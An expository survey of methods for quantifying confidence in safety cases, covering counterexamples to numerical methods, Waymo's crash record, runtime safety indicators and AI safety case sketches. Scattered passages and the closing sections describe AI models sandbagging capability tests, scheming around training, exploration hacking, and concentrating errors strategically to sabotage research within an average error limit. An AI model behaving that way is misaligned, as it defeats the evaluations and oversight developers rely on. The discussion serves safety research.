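Bloomfield and Rushby say that they invented the inputs. Their printed tables also give about 14%, not 33%. The result reaches 33% only if an incorrect program passes a faulty oracle 86% of the time, instead of the printed 30%. The lesson about the oracle holds either way, but the example shows how easily an error in one cell can go unnoticed. A network also takes more thought than a calculation on the argument tree. The tree does not record that the program and the oracle share a specification, so a person has to notice this and add the arrows.

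A probability of 50% can mean either balanced evidence or no evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory separates the two cases by letting an assessor leave part of the belief uncommitted. Suppose a road test gives 0.8 belief that the detector meets its limit and leaves 0.2 uncommitted, while a simulation gives 0.6 belief and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. Dempster's rule for independent sources multiplies the uncommitted parts to get 0.08, so the combined belief is 0.92. When no evidence counts against the claim, the rule gives the same result as multiplying doubts.

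If the simulation instead gives 0.6 belief that the detector *fails* its limit, the two sources contradict each other on 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of the total. Dempster's rule discards that part and scales up the rest, which leaves 0.62 belief that the detector meets the limit, 0.23 that it does not, and 0.15 uncommitted. These combined figures no longer show how sharply the test and the simulation disagreed, and an engineer would want to know why they did. Researchers have proposed many other rules for handling conflict. Bloomfield and Rushby see this variety as a sign that the details remain unsettled, and they prefer to treat contrary evidence as a defeater and resolve it before calculating anything.

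### Methods that follow the argument tree

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) extends subjective logic, the formalism of belief, disbelief and uncertainty described earlier, from single measurements to a whole argument. The assessor gives an opinion on each piece of evidence and, for each link in the argument tree, states how far the conclusion would hold if the premise were true and if it were false. Different operations then combine premises that must all hold, premises that are alternatives, and independent sources that support one claim.

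In Herd and colleagues' worked example of a system with two hazards, mixed evidence gives the top claim a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Even perfect evidence gives a belief of only 0.86, because every link in the argument adds a little uncertainty. A developer could therefore see whether to improve the evidence or the reasoning. But the operations for combining claims and accumulating evidence assume independent sources, and they accept that sources often aren't independent, for instance when several measurements use the same data set. The method also requires more judgements as the argument grows.

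Certus, which its developers describe in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026), lets assessors express belief in words. They choose from nine levels, from "reject" to "certain", and write a rule for each step, such as taking the lowest level among the supporting claims. The rule is visible and easy to change, but Certus does not determine which rule is right, so two careful assessors could still reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

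For a trained model, shared causes of error are usually the main concern. The same images may support claims about recall, calibration and robustness, and one sandbagging model may fail every dangerous-capability test. Bayesian networks can represent this dependence, whereas Herd and colleagues leave it to future work. A developer could use the simpler rules for most of the tree and a small network for the few steps where one hidden fault could affect several results.

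### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, looked for examples in which proposed methods give implausible answers, since a method's supporters usually demonstrate it on an example in which the answer looks reasonable. At NASA, they collected 12 proposals from 15 papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced each proposal's own example where they could, then changed it while keeping its rules and weights, so that nobody could blame a bad result on their choice of settings. They found an implausible result for nine of the 12. Two of the others had no example they could reproduce, and the example for the last was not suited to a fair variation.

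One counterexample uses a Dempster-Shafer method that calculates how sufficient the evidence is for a claim. Its example system has 21 hazards. Formal verification supports the claim that engineers have eliminated each of the first 20, and fault analysis and testing support the claim that the last is rare enough. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence for one hazard strongly unfavourable. Finally, they kept the system and its evidence the same but listed 19 of the hazards as one.

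| Version of the argument | Sufficiency of the top claim | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 21 hazards, favourable evidence for all | 0.801 | 0.099 |
| 21 hazards, strongly unfavourable evidence for one | 0.765 | 0.096 |
| The same system and evidence, with 19 hazards listed as one | 0.079 | 0.868 |

The method accepts the argument in the middle row, although the evidence suggests that one hazard remains. It rejects the argument in the last row, which describes the same system. Favorable evidence about 19 hazards outweighed unfavorable evidence about another, and the result depended on how the analysts divided their list of hazards.

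The other counterexample applies a Bayesian-network method to an argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. In the original example, the assessor is 85% confident that the list of hazards is complete, and the calculated confidence in safety is 89.5%. Raising confidence in the list to 99.9% gives 90.0%. Lowering it to 0.1% gives 86.4%, so an assessor who is almost certain that the list leaves out hazards would still be highly confident that the system is safe.

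Some failures came from the questions used in a method. In one method, the score for a list of hazards depends partly on whether different people wrote and checked it and whether information exists about their competence. A list would therefore score very highly if one engineer wrote it, another independent engineer checked it, and both had a well-documented history of incompetence.

Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that the methods worked, and found empirical support for only two proposals. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged small arguments, and the method's answers differed from a student's by about as much as the student's own answers differed when repeated. However, the researchers had used the same answers to set the method's parameters, and the students may not have judged as experienced assessors would. For the other proposal, 21 safety experts watched a presentation,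 and 13 agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, but their opinions are not a measurement of its accuracy.

Graydon and Holloway concluded that no one could justify relying on any of these methods to decide whether to put a critical system into service. They did not claim to refute the underlying theories of probability. They asked for evidence that different assessors get similar results, that equally acceptable arguments for one system get similar scores, and that systems with lower scores have more accidents.

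### How far the reply meets the objection

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that most of the counterexamples could not arise in Assurance 2.0, because assessors must establish that an argument is sound before they calculate anything. A hazard with strongly unfavourable evidence would be a sustained defeater, and nobody would accept a claim of completeness in which they had 0.1% confidence. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that soundness must come first because, if the smaller claims merely suggest the larger one, the gap between them may hide a safety flaw, and a high number would not narrow that gap.

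The counterexample of the incomplete list of hazards also no longer works against the newer rules, because they multiply by the confidence that the list is complete. If confidence in the other parts of the argument is 90%, the result is 89.9% when confidence in completeness is 99.9%, 76.5% when it is 85%, and 0.09% when it is 0.1%.

The reply is weaker against the example with many hazards. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident about each of 20 hazards and 70% confident about the 21st, and accepts all 21 claims as probably true. With equal weights, the average is 93.8%, but the probability that every hazard is under control cannot exceed 70%, and is about 25% if the doubts are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a numerical assessment will draw attention to weak claims of this kind. It will if someone reads the figures for individual hazards, but the weak claim is not visible in the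 overall figure. They also suggest the older, harsher rules as a supplementary check, which is essential in this case.

Bloomfield and Rushby also call the objection about dividing up claims contrived. If an argument has two equally weighted parts with confidence of 95% and 50%, the average is 72.5%. Splitting the stronger part into ten claims at 95%, each with the same weight as the weaker part, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that confidence in each smaller claim would fall, as it does when someone divides one test campaign into ten. But confidence in each of the ten would have to fall to about 75% to keep the average at 72.5%, and nothing guarantees that. A better remedy is to divide the original part's weight among the ten claims, which leaves the average unchanged. Assessors would then have to justify every weight by the risk it represents, rather than use equal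 weights for convenience.

Bloomfield and Rushby show that their rules are consistent with probability theory and give sensible answers in several examples, but the reply does not provide the validation that Graydon and Holloway asked for. They report no trial of whether independent assessors agree on the inputs, or whether systems with higher scores turn out to be safer.

### Asking language models for the numbers

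Barrett and colleagues applied an earlier version of Assurance 2.0 to an inability argument about cyber misuse, and tried to make the inputs less dependent on individual opinion. The argument included the seven-day chain described above, whose three steps relied on four supporting assumptions, such as no delay between steps. With illustrative inputs, the older rules gave a confidence of 17% if the parts were independent and 0% if nobody knew how they were related. Reaching 95% for this fragment alone required about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts. Bloomfield and Rushby's newer rules do not help much here, because every link in the chain must hold.

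Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify a probability of 99.3% for a claim about the future, such as whether executives would switch off a profitable model within a day. They obtained estimates by adapting the Delphi method, in which experts give forecasts, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. In place of experts, they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, and assigned them 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies gave probabilities until their answers were close together, for at most five rounds.

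The researchers first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended, and its probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's users. Calibration is a limited test, because a forecaster who gives the same average probability every time can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters of the cyber argument was true. Its estimates for seven of them, including undisclosed attacks and pressure on evaluators, were between 62% and 73%. It gave a probability of 19% to the eighth, that models might scheme to get around further training.

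The panel's answers varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points. The procedure is therefore repeatable, but Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always answers "medium" is too. Fifty copies of one model share its training data and blind spots, whatever roles they play, so their agreement is like getting the same result from repeated tests with the same faulty labels. A stronger model might forecast better but would still have this problem. The panel would be more useful for raising objections for human experts to examine than for supplying a probability in a safety case.

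Barrett and colleagues found it more useful to compare changes in confidence. Under their assumed figures, resolving a doubt about whether monitoring would detect attacks raised confidence in the fragment from 17% to 25%, while resolving a doubt about the shutdown procedure raised it only to 20%. A team could use such comparisons to decide which doubt to investigate first, provided the ranking stays the same when the inputs vary within reasonable limits.

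### How long would an assessment take?

Graydon and Holloway noted that nobody had shown these methods to be practical for a full-sized case. Diemert and Weber estimated the work by counting the decisions an assessor must make. They modelled a case of about 350 nodes (226 claims and 132 pieces of evidence), close to the average size of six published cases. They assumed that software would supply sensible defaults, so that only one argument step in five needed special attention. On that basis, Certus would take 13 hours, a Bayesian-network method 14 and a Dempster-Shafer method 26.

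Diemert and Weber based these figures on intuitive estimates of five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about an argument step, and they describe the results as rough illustrations. At five minutes each, the 132 pieces of evidence account for 11 of Certus's 13 hours. The Dempster-Shafer method takes longer mainly because the assessor must answer two questions about each piece of evidence. If answering both took five minutes in total, the method would take about 15 hours, and most of the difference from Certus would disappear.

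The model is therefore weak evidence about which method is quickest, but it suggests that calculating confidence takes little time once people understand the evidence. Five minutes might be enough to check that someone approved a document, but not to decide whether a set of test images represents a city or whether testers brought out a language model's full ability. If each piece of evidence needed an hour, all three methods would take well over 130 hours. Any serious review requires most of that work, whether or not it expresses confidence as a number.

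### Do numbers clarify the decision?

Bloomfield and Rushby give one example in favor of using numbers and one against. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. A percentage would have exposed the disagreement. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, engineers were seriously worried about how its seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that made a catastrophe look very unlikely.

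The argument for numbers is strongest when a developer has to compare options. Standards for aircraft, cars and industrial equipment require more rigorous work on the parts that pose the greatest risk. A calculation can show where less testing would lower confidence slightly and where it would lower it a lot. It also makes people state whether two pieces of evidence are independent, which they can avoid doing if they just write "strong combined evidence".

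Numbers are harder to defend as a pass mark. According to Nešić (2021), the idea behind many of the methods is to accept a claim once the calculated belief exceeds a set threshold. Graydon and Holloway found that few proposals specified the threshold or how to use the result, so a decision-maker given a figure of 80% cannot tell whether it means "release" or "stop". Bloomfield and Rushby mention that practitioners distrust numerical methods, and on this point their distrust is reasonable.

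In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) object that a number does not show how much its author knew. A figure of 90% looks the same whether it comes from thousands of observations or a guess, and so does any product calculated from it. They instead label each claim "true", "false" or "uncertain". An assessor may call a claim true or false only if the evidence is consistent, representative, trustworthy and based on sound methods, or if someone can enforce the claim or detect when it stops holding. If the justification for a step in the argument is uncertain or false, the conclusion is uncertain.

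Hafver and colleagues give the example of a trained model that looks for cracks in photographs. Strong evidence shows that it finds about as many as human experts do in the same photographs. But experts might find more cracks when they inspect the structure in person, and nobody has settled this, so the claim that the model matches a physical inspection remains uncertain. The method draws attention to this missing comparison, which an average might have hidden. Its weakness is that every unresolved doubt has the same effect, however small. Hafver and colleagues think this is right because people should not accept an argument with uncertainties left in it. But a pedestrian detector in city traffic will always have some, and the developer still has to decide which to reduce first. Nobody has yet tried the method on real cases.

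A number helps most when it states what happens if the argument is wrong. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the fact that people can rarely assert a safety claim with certainty. Bloomfield and Rushby's report includes a formula that takes this into account:

$$R = P_{ok}\,R_{ok} + (1 - P_{ok})\,R_{\neg ok}$$

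Here *P*ₒₖ is the confidence that the argument is right, *R*ₒₖ is the risk if it is right, and *R*¬ₒₖ is the risk if it is wrong. Suppose the detector's safety case supports a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, but the rate could be 1 in 100 if the case is wrong. At 95% confidence, the overall expected rate is about 6 in 10,000. At 99%, it is about 2 in 10,000. Most of the expected misses at 95% come from the possibility that the case is wrong, so better evidence about its assumptions would be worth more than any improvement in the detector under the conditions already tested. This conclusion depends on the 1 in 100 figure. If the miss rate when the case is wrong were only 1 in 1,000, the overall rates would be about 1.5 and 1.1 in 10,000, and the extra confidence would matter much less. A developer should repeat the calculation with several values for the risk if the case is wrong, and report which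 ones would change the decision to release.

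## What does experience after release add?

Once people use a system, its developer can begin to find out whether the safety case was right. Real use includes day and night in their true proportions, and far more encounters than any test. But the developer gets this evidence only after the system has exposed people to the risk, and it is useful only if someone has decided what to look for.

### A loop around the safety case

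Continuous assurance means checking a safety case for as long as the system is in use. The developer writes down the assumptions behind the case, chooses measurements that would reveal whether any are false, and collects those measurements in operation. If an assumption fails, the developer revises the case or restricts the system. Burton and Herd describe this as an outer loop around development, in which observations from the road lead to changes in the requirements, the data and the argument.

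After release, a developer can detect that some assumptions have failed before anyone is hurt. The detector in an earlier example misses far more pedestrians by night than by day, so it stays within its limit of 1 miss in 10,000 only while night encounters make up less than 9.1% of the total. The developer can log the time of every encounter and treat a night share above 9% as a sign that the safety case no longer holds, without waiting for a miss. The simplest response would be to stop driving at night.

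Abeywickrama and colleagues propose software that would reopen a claim when a monitor detects a false assumption, or when confidence falls below a set level such as 0.95. Engineers would then decide which evidence to renew first, based on how critical the claim is and how much the work would cost. So far the team has built only the part that works before release. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) develops the Certus method, which also has a step for setting operational criteria before monitoring starts. Setting the criteria early matters because a company that already has cars on the road has a reason to explain away an alarm.

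### An indicator for the pedestrian detector

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, calls these measurements safety performance indicators. Each compares a measurement with a threshold and is linked to a specific claim in the safety case. Lagging indicators, such as crashes, count harm that has already happened. Leading indicators, such as detections with low confidence, can warn earlier.

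The developer could check the claim that the detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000 by comparing the camera's detections with those of a laser scanner on the same car. Suppose the fleet records 50,000 encounters with pedestrians a week, and pre-release tests suggest that the detector misses 1 in 100,000. The developer sets the alarm at three or more misses in a week.

| True miss rate | Expected misses per week | Probability of an alarm that week |
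|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 1.4% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 2.5 | 46% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 88% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 10 | 99.7% |

A detector that performs as well as expected would set off a false alarm about once in 70 weeks, and one that had deteriorated to the limit would probably set off an alarm within a week. But the indicator depends on the scanner. If the scanner fails to detect half of the people the detector misses, a detector at the limit produces only 2.5 recorded misses a week, and the chance of an alarm within a week drops from 88% to 46%.

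### Updating confidence while the system runs

In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) connect such an indicator to the belief, disbelief and uncertainty described earlier. Their example is a detector of traffic cones at motorway roadworks. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. For the claim about the detector's performance, these results give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then added some uncertainty to allow for doubts about the data.

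While the car drives, a monitor checks each video frame. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Every ten frames, the monitor turns its counts into an opinion about the indicator. One violation in ten frames gives a belief of 9/12, a disbelief of 1/12 and an uncertainty of 2/12. The update rule is

$$\omega' = \neg\,\omega_{SPI} \boxtimes (\omega \oplus \omega_{SPI})$$

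Here *ω* is the opinion about the claim and *ω*ₛₚᵢ is the opinion about the indicator. The operation ⊕ adds the new evidence to the old, and ⊠ then moves some belief into disbelief as a penalty, in proportion to the disbelief in the indicator. Confidence therefore rises slightly after ten clean frames but falls immediately after a single violation.

The penalty is large compared with the effect of the counts. Without the added uncertainty, adding nine good frames and one bad one to the test figures lowers the belief only from 0.9558 to 0.9555. If the penalty then moves 1/12 of the belief into disbelief, the belief falls to about 0.88, and the detector needs about 4,400 clean frames to recover. Herd and Heinemann intended this, because they want a violation to prompt action and consider a lack of violations only weak evidence of safety.

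When the method was tested in a driving simulator, uncertainty turned into disbelief as violations accumulated, and belief rose slowly in a stretch without violations. After a short drive at night, much of the uncertainty remained because the monitor had collected too little evidence. These results show that the rule behaves as intended, but not that its confidence figures match how safe a car is. The simulator also gave the monitor the position of every cone, which a real car would have to get from another sensor. The method assumes that successive ten-frame windows are independent, although they may show the same cones.

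The result is better read as an alarm than as a probability. With the same simple penalty, belief in a detector that violates the threshold in 1 frame in 1,000 would be only about 1% after a million frames. As evidence accumulates, each clean frame adds less belief, but each violation still removes a twelfth of it. Herd and Heinemann suggest reducing the weight of old evidence for indicators that lack fresh data, and doing the same here would limit this effect.

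### Waymo's record

The largest published operational record for a driverless system comes from Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. The comparison leaves out motorways and adjusts for where in each city Waymo's cars drive most.

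| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85% to 97% |

The intervals in this table are calculated from the crash counts and treat the human rate as exact, so they cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes. The human rate is also uncertain because people do not report every crash. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 74%, which is still large.

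Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, instead dealt with under-reporting by reading the description of each driverless crash and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). The study still relied on Waymo for the mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

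Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% relative to drivers of the newest cars. Waymo took part in that analysis, but three different ways of counting crashes all show a large benefit.

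Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars, which have no occupants to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. Empty cars cannot explain most of the difference, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

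The record is much weaker on deaths. In the human data that Teoh and colleagues used, drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, the 50 million Waymo miles in their study would have included about 1.1 fatal crashes, and an average human fleet would have had none about a third of the time. Over 271.3 million miles, the expected number is about 6. Waymo's table contains only three crashes with serious injury or death. If all three were fatal, a human fleet would still do at least as well 15% of the time. If none were fatal, chance would be a poor explanation for the difference. Waymo does not publish a separate figure for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

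Deaths are also hard to interpret because the count includes them regardless of who was at fault. NBC Bay Area described a collision in San Francisco in January 2025 as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. CBS News reported in *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) that a man died in Dallas in August 2026, after the period covered by Waymo's figures, when a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. With so few expected deaths, one or two such cases could change the comparison without showing much about how well the cars drive.

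### What a good record can miss

A mileage total covers many versions of the software. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because each release alone has too few. Suppose the newest release has driven 20 million miles without a serious crash. At 95% confidence, its serious crash rate is below 0.15 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. That is much weaker evidence than the total gives, and a developer who wants to use the total must argue that the new release is no worse than the old ones.

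A safety record in one place or on one type of road also does not establish safety elsewhere. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% above the human rate, based on just two crashes. They warn that their results may not apply to future locations. Waymo's published comparison also excludes motorways, because the company has driven too few miles on them. In November 2026, California called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and took them off motorways after repeated incidents at roadworks (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused motorway rides throughout the country. The restriction is consistent with the low crash rates, because those rates do not cover motorways.

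Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a question to a remote assistant, who answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, lists this among multiple reports of Waymos passing stopped school buses in the city. Such cases continued despite several attempted fixes, according to School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student*. A leading indicator that counted illegal passes would have exposed the problem even if no child was ever in the way. The case also shows that the indicator should cover the remote assistants as well as the software.

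Incident counts need a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that reported incidents with autonomous cars rose slightly over time, while incidents per million miles fell. Neither trend was statistically significant, and the mileage data covered only California, while the incidents came from several places. Even so, the count alone would have suggested that the danger was growing, when the more likely explanation for the rise was that there were more cars.

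### Releasing in stages

A developer can limit the harm from a mistaken safety case by deploying the system on a small scale first. Waymo's driverless miles in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, according to figures that Teoh and colleagues quote. Human drivers there had 1.33 injury crashes per million miles. A system with ten times that rate would have had about one injury crash over the 2020 mileage and about 280 over the 2024 mileage.

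The zero-failure bound gives a rough rule for the size of each stage. After *n* miles without a given kind of crash, the rate is at most about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. If the next stage covers *m* miles, then

$$\text{expected crashes in the next stage} \;\le\; \frac{3m}{n}$$

Doubling the total mileage therefore adds at most 3 expected crashes of that kind, while a stage ten times as long as everything before it could add 30. The rule assumes that the software and the conditions stay the same. In Los Angeles, Waymo went from 140,000 driverless miles in 2023 to 5.03 million in 2024, about 36 times as many. Experience in that city alone could not have justified such an increase, so the company also needed an argument that what it had learned in Phoenix and San Francisco would apply there.

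Small stages also produce little evidence about rare harms. Waymo's 74,000 miles in 2020 were too few to reveal a fault that causes one death per 10 million miles. Staging works best when a serious weakness also produces frequent minor failures, such as hard braking or small collisions, that people can notice before the fleet grows.

### Dynamic safety cases for language models

In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues proposed applying the same loop to advanced AI models. They combined arguments that software can check with the safety performance indicators of UL 4600, so that a developer can partly automate revisions to the case when the system or its surroundings change. They demonstrated this on a template for a case about offensive cyber abilities. They stressed that for severe risks, the first version of the argument still has to be correct.

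Indicators for an inability argument differ from those for the pedestrian detector. One missed pedestrian is compatible with a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, but a safety case's claim that a model cannot do something is false if a single user gets the model to do it. A leading indicator would be the model's score when testers repeat the original tests with newer prompts and tools. If the score rises above a level set in advance, the developer should reopen the claim, even if nobody has misused the model.

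Developers have adopted parts of this loop. OpenAI's comparison of predicted and real misbehaviour, described earlier, monitored usage with a proper denominator, and Anthropic looked for incidents by searching its transcripts for break-ins. Anthropic also followed its 2025 report on sabotage risk with a new risk report in 2026. Such a report becomes a dynamic safety case only if it also states which measurements would make the developer withdraw a claim.

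Incident reporting is becoming a legal duty for both self-driving cars and AI models. When a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told the American road-safety regulator the same day and filed a formal report on 28 January, according to NHTSA (2026). The regulator opened an investigation that day. The NTSB reports that the child had minor injuries. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

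A car company usually learns of a serious crash, but a language model's developer may never learn that someone used its advice to cause harm. The user may split a dangerous task into harmless-looking requests or carry out the last steps elsewhere. If the developer has published the model's weights, people can run copies on their own computers. The developer can't monitor or withdraw those copies, so the safety case made before release has to be stronger.

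### Who bears the risk of learning?

Critics can object that learning from use turns the public into test subjects. Pedestrians who cross in front of a driverless car have not agreed to the risk, unlike passengers who choose to ride in one. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian. In 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues note that these two crashes were enough to shut down the companies' programmes, but the shutdowns came only after people had been harmed.

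Waymo answers that delaying release also leads to deaths. It cites a RAND Corporation model in which releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The argument is sound if the cars are safer when released. It cannot justify releasing a car to find out whether it is safer. Waymo itself says that its safety case, not its crash record, must establish this before release. The later record suggests that pedestrians have benefited, but nobody could have known that from 74,000 miles.

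Before driverless release, a developer can collect some evidence in ways that put fewer people at risk. In shadow mode, for example, the new software processes real scenes while a human or an older system controls the car. This can reveal missed pedestrians without endangering anyone, but it can't show how other road users would react to the software's driving. Testing with a human safety driver can reveal more, at some risk. The developer then needs driverless release only to answer the remaining questions, and can do it on a small scale with a stated condition for stopping.

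This defence works for limited harms that a developer can detect and stop. If a model could help someone cause thousands of deaths, the first clear evidence that its safety case was wrong might be the disaster itself. Years without a disaster would be weak reassurance, because a risk of 1 in 100 a year leaves a 90% chance of ten years without one. Monitoring may still catch preparations or near misses, but developers have to gather the main evidence against such a harm before release.

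## Which research would remove most of the remaining uncertainty?

A developer can reduce some doubts about a system by testing it harder, but others depend on questions that no single developer can settle, such as whether two kinds of test tend to miss the same faults. Researchers can choose among these questions by asking how much doubt rests on each, how likely an answer is to change a decision, what the work would cost, and how many safety cases could use the answer. Barrett, Fox, Krook and others ranked doubts within one case by how much resolving each would raise confidence, but extra confidence is useful in practice only if someone acts on it.

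### What an answer is worth

Health economists face the same problem when they decide which clinical trials to fund, and they address it with value-of-information analysis. *Priority setting for research in health care* (Philips, Claxton and colleagues, 2006) explains the method using a group of heart drugs as an example. ACTA, an Australian clinical trials organisation, describes the basic idea as multiplying the probability of making the wrong decision by the resulting loss to get the expected gain from removing the uncertainty.

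Suppose a system is unsafe with probability 10%. Releasing it gains 5 if it is safe and loses 100 if it is unsafe, and holding it back gives 0. Releasing it without more evidence has an expected value of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5, so the developer should hold it back. With a perfect test, the developer would release the system only if it is safe, for an expected gain of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is the most that any research could be worth for this one decision.

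Test A catches 80% of unsafe systems and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe ones. If the developer releases the system only after a clear result, the expected value is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 5 \;-\; 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 100 = 4.05 - 2 = 2.05$$

Test B catches 50% of unsafe systems and raises false alarms on only 1% of safe ones. The same calculation gives 4.455 − 5 = −0.545. A clear result lowers the probability that the system is unsafe from 10% to 5.3%, but release makes sense only below 4.8%. The developer would hold the system back whatever the result, so Test B has no value for this decision.

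The developer needs a clear result to be at least 2.2 times as probable for a safe system as for an unsafe one. This ratio is 4.5 for Test A and 1.98 for Test B. In the audits of models with planted behaviours, the best tool had a ratio of at most about 2.4. An audit of that quality would be worth at most 0.3 here, and worth nothing if it raised false alarms on more than about 7% of safe models.

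These values depend on the decision as well as the test. If the system were unsafe with probability 2%, the developer would release it without testing. Test B would then be worth 0.95, because an alarm would stop the release. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 100 and the probability stayed at 10%, a clear result would need a ratio above 222 to justify release, so neither test would help. If a company intends to release its system whatever the tests find, no test has any value for that decision.

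*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines safety evaluations in which testers try to provoke harmful answers from language models. It argues that before paying for a test, a laboratory can use a harm rate, a sample size and a standard of evidence to calculate what a clean result would allow it to claim. The paper compares current practice with early drug approvals, when regulators took the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. Thalidomide and other failures led to the modern requirement for trials that are large enough and planned in advance.

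### Safety case sketches as a way to find gaps

According to UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI*, nobody can yet build a full safety case for the risks of models much more advanced than today's. The institute's researchers instead write sketches that set out the argument a developer might one day make and mark where evidence is missing. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) does this for a claim that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. In 2025, UK AISI's alignment team built its research agenda around this method. The team turns each gap into a separate problem and looks for specialists, for example in game theory or complexity theory, who can work on it without mastering the whole argument.

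The most detailed example is by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, who imagine an AI company using a slightly superhuman model to do research. People could not reliably judge its work, so the company would train it through debate. One copy of the model breaks an answer into smaller claims, another estimates how probable each claim is, and a simulated human judge settles the last point in dispute. In use, the model works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The company would have to defend four claims:

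1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit *ε*.
4. The model cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The last claim depends heavily on where the errors fall. Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions in each run, *ε* is 1 in 1,000, and sabotaging a paper takes 10 bad actions. If errors occur at random, the chance of 10 or more in one run is about 1 in 9 million. But a model that chooses its errors could make 10 in one run and none in the next 99. It would have sabotaged a paper with an average error rate of 1 in 10,000, well within the limit. UK AISI's agenda identifies this kind of strategic control over failures as the worst case for safety.

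The largest gap is that Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies during training so that training cannot reinforce them. They also give no evidence for their supporting claims that exploration hacking is the main way training could go wrong, which they call "mostly a hunch", and that small changes in the estimated probabilities would not change the outcome of a debate. In experiments, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters have information the judges lack, but this has not carried over to debates without that advantage. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

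The sketch is still useful as a research plan, because a way to detect exploration hacking would help any argument that relies on a model having learned what its training rewarded, even if debate never works.

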